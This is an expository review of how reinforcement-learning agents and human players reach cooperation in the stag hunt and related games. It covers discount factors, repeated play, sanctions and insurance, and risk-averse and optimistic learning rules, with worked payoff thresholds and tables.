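Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, found a critical discount factor in a game with two states, each a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The game was likely to switch states when the agents chose different actions and likely to stay in the same state when they chose the same one. The agents did best by taking turns, with each exploiting the other in one of the states, which earned each an average of 5 points per step. They always defected when the discount factor was below the critical value. Above it, they learned to take turns or came close, but only if their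 initial probabilities of cooperating were slightly uneven, at 0.51 and 0.49.

When agents started from exactly even odds, there was no critical discount factor, and no learner came close to taking turns. The model contains no random noise, so two identical agents that start with the same policy always change it in the same way and can never take on different roles. As Barfuss and colleagues point out, this game tests coordination more than cooperation. They also tried a two-state game in which the agents only had to cooperate. In that game, a large enough γ produced cooperation from even odds, although agents that played either state's game on its own defected.

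*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives exact thresholds on γ for agents that react to past play. In its donation game, a player can give up 1 point to give its partner 3. The payoffs are therefore *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = −1 and *d* = 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Under a rule called Grim Trigger, agents cooperate only as long as both have always done so. An agent that defects gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round, so the rule is stable only if γ is above 1/3. Under another rule, win-stay, lose-shift, an agent cooperates if both chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise. Cooperation resumes sooner after a lapse under this rule, which is stable only if γ is above 1/2.

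In the stag hunt, both rules are stable at any γ, so these thresholds do not apply. When both agents follow the same rule, they always either hunt stag together or take hares together, and an agent that deviates loses reward at once and gains nothing later. So agents don't need patience to keep hunting stag together, although it can help them start.

Geng and colleagues simulated a one-shot stag hunt and varied the number of interactions that agents collected between updates. Agents that started by hunting hares switched to joint hunting sooner when they learned from smaller batches, because small samples fluctuate more and can push the agents' estimates across the threshold by chance. When stag is risk dominant and exploration is rare, these chance shifts move agents towards joint hunting more often than away from it.

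Several other studies found more cooperation at higher discount factors (γ), but through mechanisms that the basic stag hunt lacks. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites a study of the prisoner's dilemma in which clusters of cooperators grew with γ until everyone cooperated. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) reports tests with γ between 0.1 and 0.9 on agents with reputations. Higher values generally increased cooperation, as did lower learning rates, because a good reputation brings benefits only later. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents built on language models played the donation game with γ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and most models cooperated more when γ was higher.

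Agents with a high γ may also need the right amount of exploration to cooperate. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which defection degrades the environment. If agents cared enough about the future, moderate exploration weakened their preference for defecting, which helped preserve the environment and made cooperation more valuable. Agents could then end up cooperating from every starting point.

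### Meeting the same partner again

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it cannot add a better outcome to a stag hunt. As Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, the joint hunt is already the best outcome and an equilibrium. Repetition does give agents the chance to lead a partner towards the joint hunt and to return to it after a mistake.

Suppose both agents in the running example are taking hares, but the partner plays tit-for-tat, copying the other agent's move from the previous round. An agent that switches to stag loses 4 in the first round, since it gets −2 instead of 2, but gains 3 in every later round because the partner now hunts stag too. The switch is worthwhile if 4 < 3γ/(1 − γ), or γ > 4/7, which is the same threshold as *p*\*. If the partner is certain to respond, a patient enough agent therefore gains from switching even when it expects the partner to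 take a hare in the first round.

If the partner might not respond, whether hunting stag is worth trying depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose ten remain and the agent hunts stag once, losing 4. If the partner joins in from the next round on, the agent gains 3 in each of the other nine rounds, or 27 in total, so a 15 per cent chance of a response is enough to justify the attempt. With three rounds left, the chance has to be at least 67 per cent, and with two left, the attempt is never worthwhile.

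The same calculation helps explain why memory did not help Tang and colleagues' agents coordinate in their ten-round game. Hunting alone cost 50 points, so an agent that did so for one round to draw its partner away from hares would have lost 51 points compared with taking a hare. Nine rounds of joint hunting would have recovered only 27 of those points. The agents could still have earned more by hunting together from the first round, but neither would have gained by starting alone.

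*On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt* (Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues, 2002) provides early evidence that learners can use repetition. Its Q-learners remembered the previous round and played 500 rounds per game, with γ fixed at 0.9. When paired with a tit-for-tat partner, the learner ended up hunting stag with it in every game, even when the partner began with hare. The learner could therefore get a partner that started with hare to switch to stag. If the partner always hunted hare, the learner always did too.

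When both agents were learning, they ended at the joint hunt in about 73 per cent of games and at joint hare-taking in 13 per cent. Memory may not explain the high success rate, because the game was easy. Its payoffs were *a* = 5, *b* = 3, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, so *p*\* was only 1/3 and stag was risk dominant. The averaging rule gives a success rate of 78 per cent for two policy gradient learners with no memory, equal noiseless steps and random starting probabilities. The comparison is rough because the learners differ, and Fang and colleagues did not report a version without memory.

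A longer memory gives an agent more information to use but also more to learn. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) treats each remembered history as a separate situation. Two players with two actions each produce 4 possible histories of one round and 256 of four rounds. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a learner that remembered four rounds reached steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner after about 180 rounds, compared with almost 500 for one that remembered a single round. Against a partner that always did the opposite of the learner's last move, the longer memory didn't help, and the learner became worse at predicting the partner's moves.

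How a pair reacts to past play also determines how much they lose from a single mistake. Suppose two agents in the running example are hunting together when one of them takes a hare by accident. If both play Grim Trigger, they never hunt together again and each loses 3 per round from then on. If both play tit-for-tat, they take turns hunting the stag alone, and each averages 0 per round, even less than it would get from hares. If both play win-stay, lose-shift, they both take hares for one round and then go back to the stag. The agent that made the mistake loses 6 points in all, and its partner loses 10.

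## Punishment by other agents

A hunter whose partner keeps taking hares can respond by taking hares too, as tit-for-tat and Grim Trigger do. In the running example, the partner then loses only the chance of later joint hunts, which a learner without memory can't take into account. A sanction takes points away directly, so it can change which action earns the most points in the current round.

### How a sanction moves the threshold

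Suppose an authority fines an agent *f* points every time it takes a hare, whatever its partner does. Both *b* and *d* fall to 2 − *f*. Fear therefore falls from 4 to 4 − *f*, and the loss from abandoning a willing partner rises from 3 to 3 + *f*. The two still add up to 7, so

*p*\* = (4 − *f*)/7.

The table also gives the chance, by the averaging rule, that two policy gradient learners with random starts reach the joint hunt.

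| Fine on every hare | *p*\* | Chance of reaching the joint hunt | Each agent's reward if both take hares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 37% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 63% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 84% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 96% | −1 |

Any fine above half a point makes stag risk dominant. Once the fine exceeds 4, even a lone stag hunter does better than a hare hunter, so hunting hares together is no longer an equilibrium. Agents that learn to hunt stag together are no longer fined. But if the fine is below 4 and the agents settle on hares, they are fined every round and end up worse off than with no fine.

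Without an authority, the hunters have to punish each other. Suppose a stag hunter whose partner deserts it always pays κ to impose a loss of δ on the deserter. The lone hunter now gets −2 − κ and the deserter 2 − δ, so

*p*\* = (4 + κ)/(7 + κ + δ).

With κ = 1 and δ = 3, *p*\* is 5/11, or 0.45, and stag becomes risk dominant. With κ = 4 and δ = 3, *p*\* is 8/14, the same as the original 4/7, because the punishment deters desertion but also lowers the payoff from hunting stag alone, and the two effects cancel. In general, *p*\* falls only if κ/δ is below (*d* − *c*)/(*a* − *b*), which is 4/3 in the running example.

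This kind of punishment cannot remove the hare equilibrium. When both agents take hares, neither has been deserted, so neither is fined. An agent that switches to stag loses κ in addition to what it would lose without punishment.

Insurance compensates a lone hunter instead of punishing the deserter. If someone repays *r* points, fear falls to 4 − *r* and the loss from desertion stays at 3, so *p*\* is (4 − *r*)/(7 − *r*). Repaying the whole loss of 2 lowers *p*\* to 0.4. The table compares insurance with the different sanctions.

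| Arrangement | *p*\* with 1 point | *p*\* with 3 points | Can it remove the hare equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on every hare | 0.43 | 0.14 | Yes, above 4 |
| Fine on deserters only, at no cost to the hunter | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |
| Fine on deserters, costing the hunter 1 point | 0.56 | 0.45 | No |
| Insurance for the lone hunter | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes, above 4 |
| Deserter compensates the lone hunter | 0.43 | 0.14 | Yes, above 4 |

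One point of insurance moves the threshold less than a one-point fine on every hare does, but agents that still settle on hares keep their full 2 points. Someone has to fund the insurance while the agents are learning, though the cost falls towards zero as the pair settles on either animal. If both choose at even odds, one of them hunts alone in half the rounds, so cover of 2 points costs the insurer an average of 1 point per round. If the deserter pays the compensation instead, no outside fund is needed, and the effect on *p*\* is the same as that of a fine on every hare.

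### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Sanctions are more often a remedy for the prisoner's dilemma than for the stag hunt. Suppose that in the version Skyrms used, with *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, an agent loses δ points for defecting against a cooperator. If δ is above 1, defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating, so joint cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Joint defection remains one too, because a lone cooperator still gets 0 instead of 1. The fine therefore turns the game into a stag hunt with a *p*\* of 1/δ. At δ = 1.5, an agent does better by cooperating only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its partner will cooperate.

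The new problem is milder because once agents cooperate, they will keep doing so. In the original dilemma, even a pair that began by cooperating would learn to stop.

A change of this kind occurs in *Evolution of Cooperative Hunting in Artificial Multi-layered Societies* (Bao and Banzhaf, 2020). Its Q-learners hunt in a hierarchy where low-ranking agents keep only a quarter of what they get from hunting stag. Two such agents receive 3.75 each from a joint hunt, while one that takes a hare as its partner hunts stag would get 4. But thieves steal a tenth of every hare, which lowers the 4 to 3.6 and turns a prisoner's dilemma into a very hard stag hunt, with a *p*\* of 0.94. Agents can also refuse to play with a partner that has taken a hare. Bao and Banzhaf varied the size of the population and its groups but kept both penalties fixed, so their results don't show how much either penalty contributed.

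Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, model punishment that becomes stronger when defectors are common and weaker when cooperators are. They use replicator equations rather than learning agents, so a strategy's share of a large population grows when it earns more than the alternative. Punishment reduces the payoff of a defector who meets a cooperator, and a separate setting determines how much of that loss the cooperator receives as compensation.

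They begin one stag hunt with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.9, *c* = −0.6 and *d* = 0, so *p*\* is 0.86. If cooperators receive 20 per cent of the defector's loss, full punishment lowers *p*\* to 0.30, but universal defection remains stable. If they receive 80 per cent, a lone cooperator under full punishment gets 0.12, more than the 0 that defectors get from each other, and universal defection is no longer stable. Without compensation, even the strongest punishment would leave *p*\* at 0.375 and universal defection stable, because defectors are not fined when they meet each other.

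Once everyone in this stag hunt cooperates, cooperation survives even if punishment disappears, but this isn't true when the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma. Ke and colleagues create that dilemma by raising *b* to 2 and keeping the other payoffs the same. With 20 per cent compensation, strong punishment turns the game into a stag hunt in which universal defection is still stable. With 40 per cent, universal defection is no longer stable, but cooperation doesn't become stable either. As cooperators become common, punishment weakens, defection again yields the higher payoff and the cycle repeats. A designer could therefore withdraw a sanction after it has brought agents to the joint hunt, but would have to keep it if cooperation was worthwhile only because of the sanction.

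### Why learners stop punishing

The calculation for punishment between hunters assumed that a deserted hunter always punishes. If punishing is a choice, an independent learner tends to unlearn it. Suppose its partner hunts stag 60 per cent of the time, and the agent loses 1 point each time it punishes. Hunting stag averages 2.2 points without punishing and 1.8 with it, while taking a hare gives 2. The agent therefore has reason to stop punishing, or to switch to hare if it can't.

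Yet punishing could benefit the punisher over time. If one sanction made the partner 1.5 percentage points more likely to join in each of the next ten hunts, the punisher would gain 7 × 0.015 × 10, or 1.05 points, slightly more than the 1 point it gave up to punish. An independent learner registers the lost point at once but doesn't attribute any later improvement to the punishment. When only one agent punishes, its own *p*\* rises from 4/7 to 5/8. With a δ of 3, its partner's falls to 2/5, so punishment directly strengthens the partner's incentive to hunt stag, not the punisher's.

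Henrich and Boyd (2001) argue that punishers in a group provide a public good, and that cooperators who leave the punishing to others can exploit them. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which cooperation can evolve if group members share the work by punishing cheaters collectively. That model concerns evolution, though, and doesn't help a single learner that sees only its own losses.

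Designers can also build punishment into the learning algorithm, so that agents don't have to learn that it is useful. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Clifton and Riché gave each agent two policies, one trained to raise the pair's total reward and the other to lower its partner's reward. Each agent tested statistically whether its partner's actions were consistent with those of a cooperative learner. If they weren't, the agent followed the punishing policy for a limited time and then returned to cooperation.

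Clifton and Riché tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting gridworld game, not in a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the algorithm reached the best joint payoff. When one copy met an ordinary learner, both ended up defecting, so the punishment protected the agent but didn't teach its partner to cooperate. The method would be weaker still in a one-shot stag hunt without extra actions. The harshest punishment an agent could impose there is to take hares, which still leaves the partner with 2. The partner also couldn't tell whether the agent was punishing it or had given up on the stag.

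### Making punishment profitable

Another solution is to reward agents for punishing. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien did this with independent Q-learners in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (2021). In each round an agent chose whether to cooperate and could also name an action to penalize. If its partner had taken that action, the partner lost 2 points and the agent gained them.

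Each of three two-player games ran 100 times for 4,000 steps, while the share of random actions fell from 100 per cent to almost zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary Q-learners both ended up defecting in some runs, but those with penalty actions consistently cooperated after about 500 steps. Penalties also brought agents close to the best result in chicken, a game where each player wants to defect if the other cooperates.

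The stag hunt gives much less evidence that penalties help. Its payoffs were *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, so *p*\* was 1/2. Ordinary Q-learners came close to the maximum reward without penalties, which left little room for improvement. The experiment can't show whether penalty actions would help learners coordinate in a harder stag hunt, such as one where a player who hunts alone loses 50 points.

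The rule also rewards an agent for predicting its partner's action, whether or not that action was harmful. If two agents reliably hunt stag, each can earn 2 extra points per round by penalizing stag. The partner would then get 2 for hunting stag and 3 for taking a hare, not counting what it earned from its own penalties. Profitable punishment could therefore undermine the joint hunt it was supposed to protect. The problem disappears if agents can penalize only deserters, or if the penalty is smaller than the 1 point an agent loses by deserting in this game.

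Some agents did learn to penalize cooperation when Schmid and colleagues trained larger groups, of 32, 64 and 128 agents, in a public goods game. In this game, members decide whether to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. More than 90 per cent of agents cooperated when penalties were available. In a group of 64, about 50 agents cooperated and penalized defectors, about 10 cooperated but penalized cooperators, and about 4 defected and penalized cooperators.

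By then nearly everyone cooperated, so agents earned far more reward by penalizing cooperators than by penalizing the few remaining defectors. Most agents may have failed to learn this only because exploration had almost stopped. The penalties in that experiment were also very large, at 160 points compared with 1 point for a contribution. The experiment therefore shows how well strong penalties can work under these conditions, but not how well agents would do with modest ones.

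### Submitting to an authority

An authority removes the need for each agent to learn to punish, but the agents in Long's model must first agree to have one. Four Q-learners moved around a 4 × 4 board, where they earned 1 point per turn for each square they held. An agent that invaded another's territory gained 10 points, and the victim lost 25. After each round of moves, the agents could vote to defer to a sovereign. If at least three did so, all four had to stay where they were and farm until the next vote, and all received a bonus. If the vote failed, those who had voted to defer lost 10 points.

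The vote is close to a stag hunt. An agent that votes to defer alone only loses points. If the bonus is 10 and we ignore what happens after the vote, an agent gains by voting to defer only if each of the other three does so more than about 56 per cent of the time. The model still penalises agents for cooperating alone, since the authority now imposes a penalty on any agent that supports it too early.

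Over three runs of 250,000 steps, Long's modified learners learned to defer reliably. Invasions fell to zero, and total reward rose quickly and stayed high. Ordinary Q-learners improved slowly and erratically. But the modified learners weren't independent, because each updated its estimates from every other agent's experience as if it had been in the same position. An agent that had voted against a successful motion even learned as though it had voted for it. The ordinary learners did not update their estimates from the sovereign's rewards.

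The experiment supports a system in which agents learn collectively to accept an authority. Because Long tested voting, shared learning and the sovereign's rewards only together, it doesn't show that independent learners could establish an authority, or that sanctions caused the improvement.

The board game was also not always a stag hunt. Long paired trained cooperative and selfish policies in 15 runs and measured their payoffs. The payoffs formed a stag hunt in about two-thirds of the runs, while in the rest an agent could gain by exploiting a cooperator. The only payoff matrix in the thesis gives 0.459 points per step for joint cooperation and 0.455 for joint defection, so the classification depends on very small differences.

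### Sanctions that protect the hare

Sanctions can also favour the worse outcome. If an authority fines every stag hunter *g* points, *p*\* rises to (4 + *g*)/7, and above a fine of 3 the joint hunt is no longer an equilibrium. Hare hunters can raise *p*\* too if each gives up 1 point to impose a loss of 3 on any partner that hunts stag. Then *p*\* is 7/11, or 0.64, whereas punishing deserters with the same point losses gives 5/11. Once everyone hunts hare, nobody has to carry out the threat, so maintaining it doesn't reduce anyone's payoff.

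Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. The model of Ke and colleagues provides an example. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.9, *c* = 0.6 and *d* = 0, cooperation is the best reply to anything the partner does, so there is no dilemma. If sanctions reduce a lone cooperator's payoff by as much as that of the defector it meets, full punishment lowers *c* to −0.3, which turns the game into a stag hunt and makes universal defection stable. A policy of punishing everyone involved in a failed hunt could have this effect, because it also punishes the agent that tried to cooperate.

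Mistakes weaken well-meant sanctions in a similar way. Suppose an authority misidentifies the action one time in ten, so it fails to fine a tenth of the hare hunters and fines a tenth of the stag hunters. A fine of *f* then raises the payoff of stag relative to hare by only 0.8*f*. The fine must exceed 5, rather than 4 without mistakes, to remove the hare equilibrium, and at that level two agents that always hunt stag together each lose an average of half a point per round. If the authority were wrong half the time, the fine would have no effect on *p*\*.

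Exploration also leads to undeserved punishment. If two agents normally hunt stag but pick at random in a tenth of rounds, each takes a hare 5 per cent of the time, and exactly one deserts the other in 9.5 per cent of rounds. If each desertion is punished with κ = 1 and δ = 3, the two agents together lose an average of 0.38 points per round, about 4 per cent of what they would otherwise earn. This loss is tolerable, but retaliation for the punishment would increase it.

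### Voluntary sanctions among people

People will pay to punish in games like the stag hunt, even when they could leave it to someone else. The usual laboratory test is the minimum-effort game, also called the weakest-link game. Each group member chooses an effort level, and the lowest level chosen determines what everyone's work is worth. Any effort level that all members share is an equilibrium, and everyone earns more at higher levels.

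In *Efficiency and Punishment in a Coordination Game*, Le Lec, Rydval and Matthey (2014) had 256 people play in fixed groups of eight, with effort ranging from 1 to 7. If we consider only efforts 1 and 7, the payoffs in euros are *a* = 2.60, *b* = *d* = 1.40 and *c* = 0.20. An individual should then choose 7 only if the chance that all seven others will is above one half. If the others choose independently, each of them must be more than 90 per cent likely to choose 7.

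The groups first played eight rounds without sanctions, and average effort fell from about 5 to 2. In the next eight rounds, 12 groups could assign punishment points, each of which cost the punisher 10 cents and the target 20 cents. Another 12 groups could send points that only expressed disapproval, and 8 groups continued without sanctions. The table gives the average of the groups' lowest efforts in the final round.

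| Second stage | Average minimum effort |
|---|---|
| Punishment | 3.7 |
| Disapproval only | 2.6 |
| No change | about 2 |

About a third of the groups with punishment reached or came close to the best outcome, and another third improved considerably. The final minimum was higher than in the unchanged groups, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Disapproval raised effort more at first, to an average of 5.0 against 4.5 with punishment, but the effect soon faded.

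Participants gave 90 per cent of their punishment points to people who had made less effort than they had. In the first round with sanctions, they kept only 30 per cent of the maximum possible earnings after paying for punishment, compared with about 70 per cent by the end. Over all eight rounds they earned no more than they had in the first stage. The early punishment was beginning to benefit earnings when the experiment ended, by which time the share of people punishing had fallen from 44 to 9 per cent.

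Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, allowed more time and made punishment cheaper relative to its effect. Groups of four students in Valencia played 20 rounds without sanctions and then 20 with them. Each member divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account that paid everyone twice the smallest contribution. Punishing cost 2 tokens and took 6 from the target. The average smallest contribution rose from 53 to 83 per cent of the maximum, and 11 of 14 groups earned more even after paying for sanctions. Every group played without sanctions first, so practice may account for part of the rise, although Le Lec and colleagues saw almost no rise in groups that continued without sanctions.

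Other students played a public goods game with the same framing, in which the total contribution mattered and a low contributor profited from what others gave. Sanctions helped much less there, and 11 of 15 groups earned less with them. Low contributors punished people who had given more in 32.9 per cent of possible cases, against 7.6 per cent in the weakest-link game. Fatas and Mateu suggest that the motives differ. In the weakest-link game, someone who contributes little gains nothing from others' larger contributions, and may only have been pessimistic about what they would do. The stag hunt resembles the weakest-link game in this respect, since a hare hunter doesn't profit from its partner's failed hunt.

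People can also refuse to play with someone. Riedl reports weakest-link experiments in which participants chose their neighbours. High performers excluded low performers early on, and the low performers responded with more effort. Groups of all sizes reached the best equilibrium, and earnings were 40 to 60 per cent higher than when participants could not choose their neighbours. Unlike a fine, exclusion immediately benefits the person who imposes it, because the excluded partner's low effort no longer affects them.

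But even a sanction that improves the incentives can discourage people who were already cooperating. In *Sanctions that Signal*, Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2011) had pairs choose effort levels from 110 to 170. Each player received the lower of the two efforts minus 0.85 times their own. A sanction in the second round took away half a point for every unit below 170. For a choice between 110 and 170, this lowered *p*\* from 0.85 to 0.35.

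When the experimenters introduced the sanction, players made more effort and expected more from their partners. In other groups, a third player who had seen the first-round efforts decided whether to introduce it. Players who had made little effort responded to this sanction much as players had to the experimenters' sanction. Those who had made a relatively high effort took it as a sign that their partner had not, and this cancelled its benefit for them. The published version of Galbiati and colleagues' *Sanctions that signal* (2013) concludes more cautiously that the signal significantly reduced the sanction's effect. An independent learner would respond only to the new payoffs, because it has no beliefs about why the sanction appeared.

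## Cautious, optimistic and prosocial learners

Fines, insurance and curricula change agents' rewards. A designer can instead change the learner, for example how it reacts to a failed hunt or how much weight it gives its partner's reward. In the stag hunt, making an agent more cautious usually makes the hare more attractive to it, even though caution may seem natural when an agent can't rely on its partner.

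### Risk aversion and loss aversion

A risk-averse learner values an uncertain reward at less than its average. It would choose a guaranteed 1.5 over a hunt that brings 5 or −2 with even odds. A loss-averse learner compares each reward with a reference point and gives a shortfall more weight than an equal gain. Risk dominance is a property of the payoffs and requires neither attitude.

One standard way to make a learner risk-averse is the entropic risk measure, which replaces the average reward with

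−(1/θ) × ln(average of exp(−θ × reward)).

When θ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. A higher θ gives bad outcomes more weight, and a negative θ makes the learner risk-seeking. In the running example, the critical belief becomes (1 − e^(−4θ))/(1 − e^(−7θ)).

| θ | −0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***p*\*** | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The effect of loss aversion depends on the reference point. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people choose, losses typically count 2.25 times as much as gains. If the reference point is the 2 points from a hare, a joint hunt is a gain of 3 and a lone hunt is a loss of 4 that counts as 9, so *p*\* is 9/12, or 0.75. If the reference point is the 5 points from a joint hunt, every other outcome is a loss, so the extra weight cancels and *p*\* is 4/7 again. Loss aversion therefore makes an agent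 that is used to hares less willing to hunt stag, but doesn't affect one that already expects its share of the stag.

### Cautious agents and erratic partners

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained risk-averse agents on a 9 × 9 board. An agent picks up a stag or a hare by walking over it. The pair scores when both agents are carrying an animal, they are next to each other and at least one chooses to interact. Two stags give each agent 4 points and two hares give each 2. In a mismatch, the agent with the hare gets 2 and the one with the stag gets nothing. After scoring, both start again empty-handed, so they can score several times in a 75-step episode.

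With *a* = 4, *b* = *d* = 2 and *c* = 0, *p*\* is 0.50, so neither action is risk dominant, although Gonzales and colleagues say the hare is. The learner's attitude to risk can therefore determine which action it chooses. Under the entropic measure, a θ of 0.5 would raise *p*\* from 0.50 to 0.73.

Pairs with the less cautious settings learned to hunt stag and earned a combined return of nearly 60 per episode, while the most cautious pairs took hares and earned about 20. The choice of animal explains only part of this gap, because two stags are worth only twice as much as two hares. A pair had to score at least 7.5 times per episode to earn 60 points, but a pair that always took hares needed only five meetings to earn 20. The cautious pairs therefore also seem to have met less often, although the hares were closer to the starting points.

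The experiment used a single random seed, so it is weak evidence about how reliably caution has this effect. It is also somewhat unclear which direction of the risk setting means more caution. Higher values do in the formula that Gonzales and colleagues give, but lower values do in their description of the experiments. The results fit the theory only if lower values meant more caution.

They then tested the trained agents with an erratic partner, replacing its move with a fixed action, such as always going in the same direction, in a growing share of steps. The hare pairs kept most of their return, while the stag pairs lost much of theirs. But these losses are relative to each pair's own earlier return. A hare pair that keeps all of its 20 points still earns less than a stag pair that loses half of its 60. In the one-shot game, a stag hunter whose partner fails 30 per cent of the time averages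 2.8 points, which is 70 per cent of its full reward but still more than a hare hunter earns.

Caution does help when a partner turns out to be much less reliable than the one the agent trained with, or when a failed hunt carries a very large penalty. If the lone-hunter payoff in the running example were −50 instead of −2, a trained stag hunter would do worse than a hare hunter even if its partner failed only one time in ten.

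Caution can also help in games without a safe option like the hare. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup together, Gonzales and colleagues found that, with their usual partner, cautious agents earned about as much as risk-neutral ones. When the partner took a fixed action in 30 per cent of steps, moderately cautious agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their return, while risk-neutral and less cautious agents kept less than 40 per cent.

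The method estimates both agents' payoffs in each situation and computes a cautious equilibrium for the pair, so the agents were not independent learners, and a designer must control how both of them train. With enough caution and randomness in the agents' choices, there is only one such equilibrium, and small errors in the estimated payoffs barely change it. This removes the risk that an estimation error will make the agents' choices jump between stag and hare, but it doesn't favour stag.

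### Caution about rewards or about updates

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers have been applying caution in the wrong place. It considers a learner that values each action at its average reward minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The reward from a hare doesn't vary, so only the stag becomes less attractive. In the running example, subtracting a tenth of the standard deviation raises *p*\* from 57 to 62 per cent. A learner that tries to protect itself from unreliable partners in this way becomes less likely to cooperate even when its partner is reliable.

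Their alternative is to be cautious about learning from failed hunts. The agent keeps a running estimate *q* of how often its partner hunts stag. After hunting stag itself, it multiplies the policy update by 1/(1 + β*q*(1 − *q*)), where β sets the strength of the effect. Updates after taking a hare keep their full size. With a positive β, the agent learns least from stag hunts when its partner is hardest to predict, so a few failures are less likely to end cooperation.

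Ganguly and colleagues conclude that this lowers *p*\*, but their argument depends on what the agent is used to earning. A policy gradient learner often subtracts a baseline, such as its average past reward, from each new reward. Suppose *a* = 5, *b* = *d* = 2 and *c* = −5, and the partner hunts stag 70 per cent of the time, so both actions average 2. If the baseline is 4, both actions average 2 points below it. With β at 1, the shortfall for stag counts as only 1.65, so the agent shifts towards stag. If the baseline is 0, both average 2 points above it, but the surplus for stag counts as only 1.65, so the agent shifts towards hare. The method can therefore help a successful pair keep hunting stag, which is its stated purpose, but it may hold back a pair that has not yet learned to do so.

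The reported size of the benefit is also uncertain. For these payoffs, Ganguly and colleagues report that *p*\* falls from 0.70 to 0.58, but their formula gives 0.679.

In one of Ganguly and colleagues' experiments, an agent with a β of 1 hunted stag more than 92 per cent of the time, ordinary PPO about 63 to 75 per cent, and an agent with a β of −1 about 10 per cent. In another, when partner noise reached 40 per cent, cooperation fell to about 50 per cent among agents with a β of 1 or 2 but stayed above 90 per cent among those with a β of 0 or −1. They call a β of 1 risk-seeking in the first case and risk-averse in the second, so the results do not show whether risk-seeking or risk-averse agents did better.

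The partner in the first experiment also acted randomly instead of learning. If its noise was symmetric, it hunted stag about half the time, and with a *p*\* of 0.7 the best reply would have been to take hares. An agent that kept hunting stag was persistent but earned less than it could have.

### Learners modelled on people

In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) used prospect theory to represent human players. In their stag hunt, *a* = 3, *b* = 2, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, so *p*\* was one half. Pairs of ordinary Q-learners without memory always ended up taking hares, but most pairs that included a prospect-theory agent ended up hunting stag.

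Loss aversion should have made the agents less likely to hunt stag. With the 1 point from joint hare-taking as the reference point, counting losses 2.25 times as much raises *p*\* from 0.50 to 0.69. In practice, prospect theory changed only about 0.4 per cent of the agents' choices, even in the pairing where it mattered most.

The ordinary Q-learners also differed from the prospect-theory learners in keeping only one estimate for each of their own actions. The prospect-theory learners kept an estimate for every combination of actions and a running forecast of what the partner would do, so they could still value the joint hunt highly after a partner had failed to turn up. This may have helped them, although Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners gained little from similar information.

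Some of the prospect-theory agents did not learn. They knew the payoffs and assumed that their partner would make the best reply to whatever they did. They therefore compared the 3 points from hunting stag together with the 1 point from both taking hare, and always hunted stag. A learner paired with one of them only had to discover that its partner was reliable.

The pattern also had exceptions. Under one rule for setting the reference point, two prospect-theory learners each hunted stag about half the time, and a prospect-theory learner paired with an ordinary one ended up taking hares. When the agents remembered the last two rounds, pairs of ordinary learners also hunted stag about half the time.

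### Optimism about failed hunts

Optimistic learners assume that many of their failures are due to a partner's exploration, and give them less weight. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced a simple version called hysteretic Q-learning in 2007. In a one-shot game, its update rule is

- new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate), if the reward is at least as high as the old estimate;
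- new estimate = old estimate + *k*α × (reward − old estimate), if the reward is lower,

where *k* is between 0 and 1. At *k* = 1 the rule is the ordinary one, and at *k* = 0 the agent ignores disappointments altogether.

After its first four stag hunts returned −2, 5, −2 and 5, the ordinary learner still preferred hare, which it valued at 0.69 against 0.58 for stag. With *k* at 0.1, the same four returns raise the estimate for stag to 0.91, and the agent keeps hunting stag.

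The optimist comes to value stag above hare on average when its partner hunts stag with a fixed probability above 4*k*/(3 + 4*k*). This threshold is 57 per cent for an ordinary learner and 12 per cent for an optimist with *k* = 0.1. Optimism also shortens recovery from a large penalty. When *c* = −100, an agent with *k* = 0.1 needs one joint hunt to recover from a single failure, while an ordinary learner needs 23.

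Optimism therefore counteracts the effect of early penalties, including relative overgeneralization. It helps much less when agents never catch the stag together, because they have no successful hunt to learn from. The designer only has to change the agent's learning rule and doesn't need to know the partner's rewards. A single optimist may be enough if its partner is an ordinary learner, because the optimist keeps hunting the stag long enough for the partner to learn that doing so is worthwhile.

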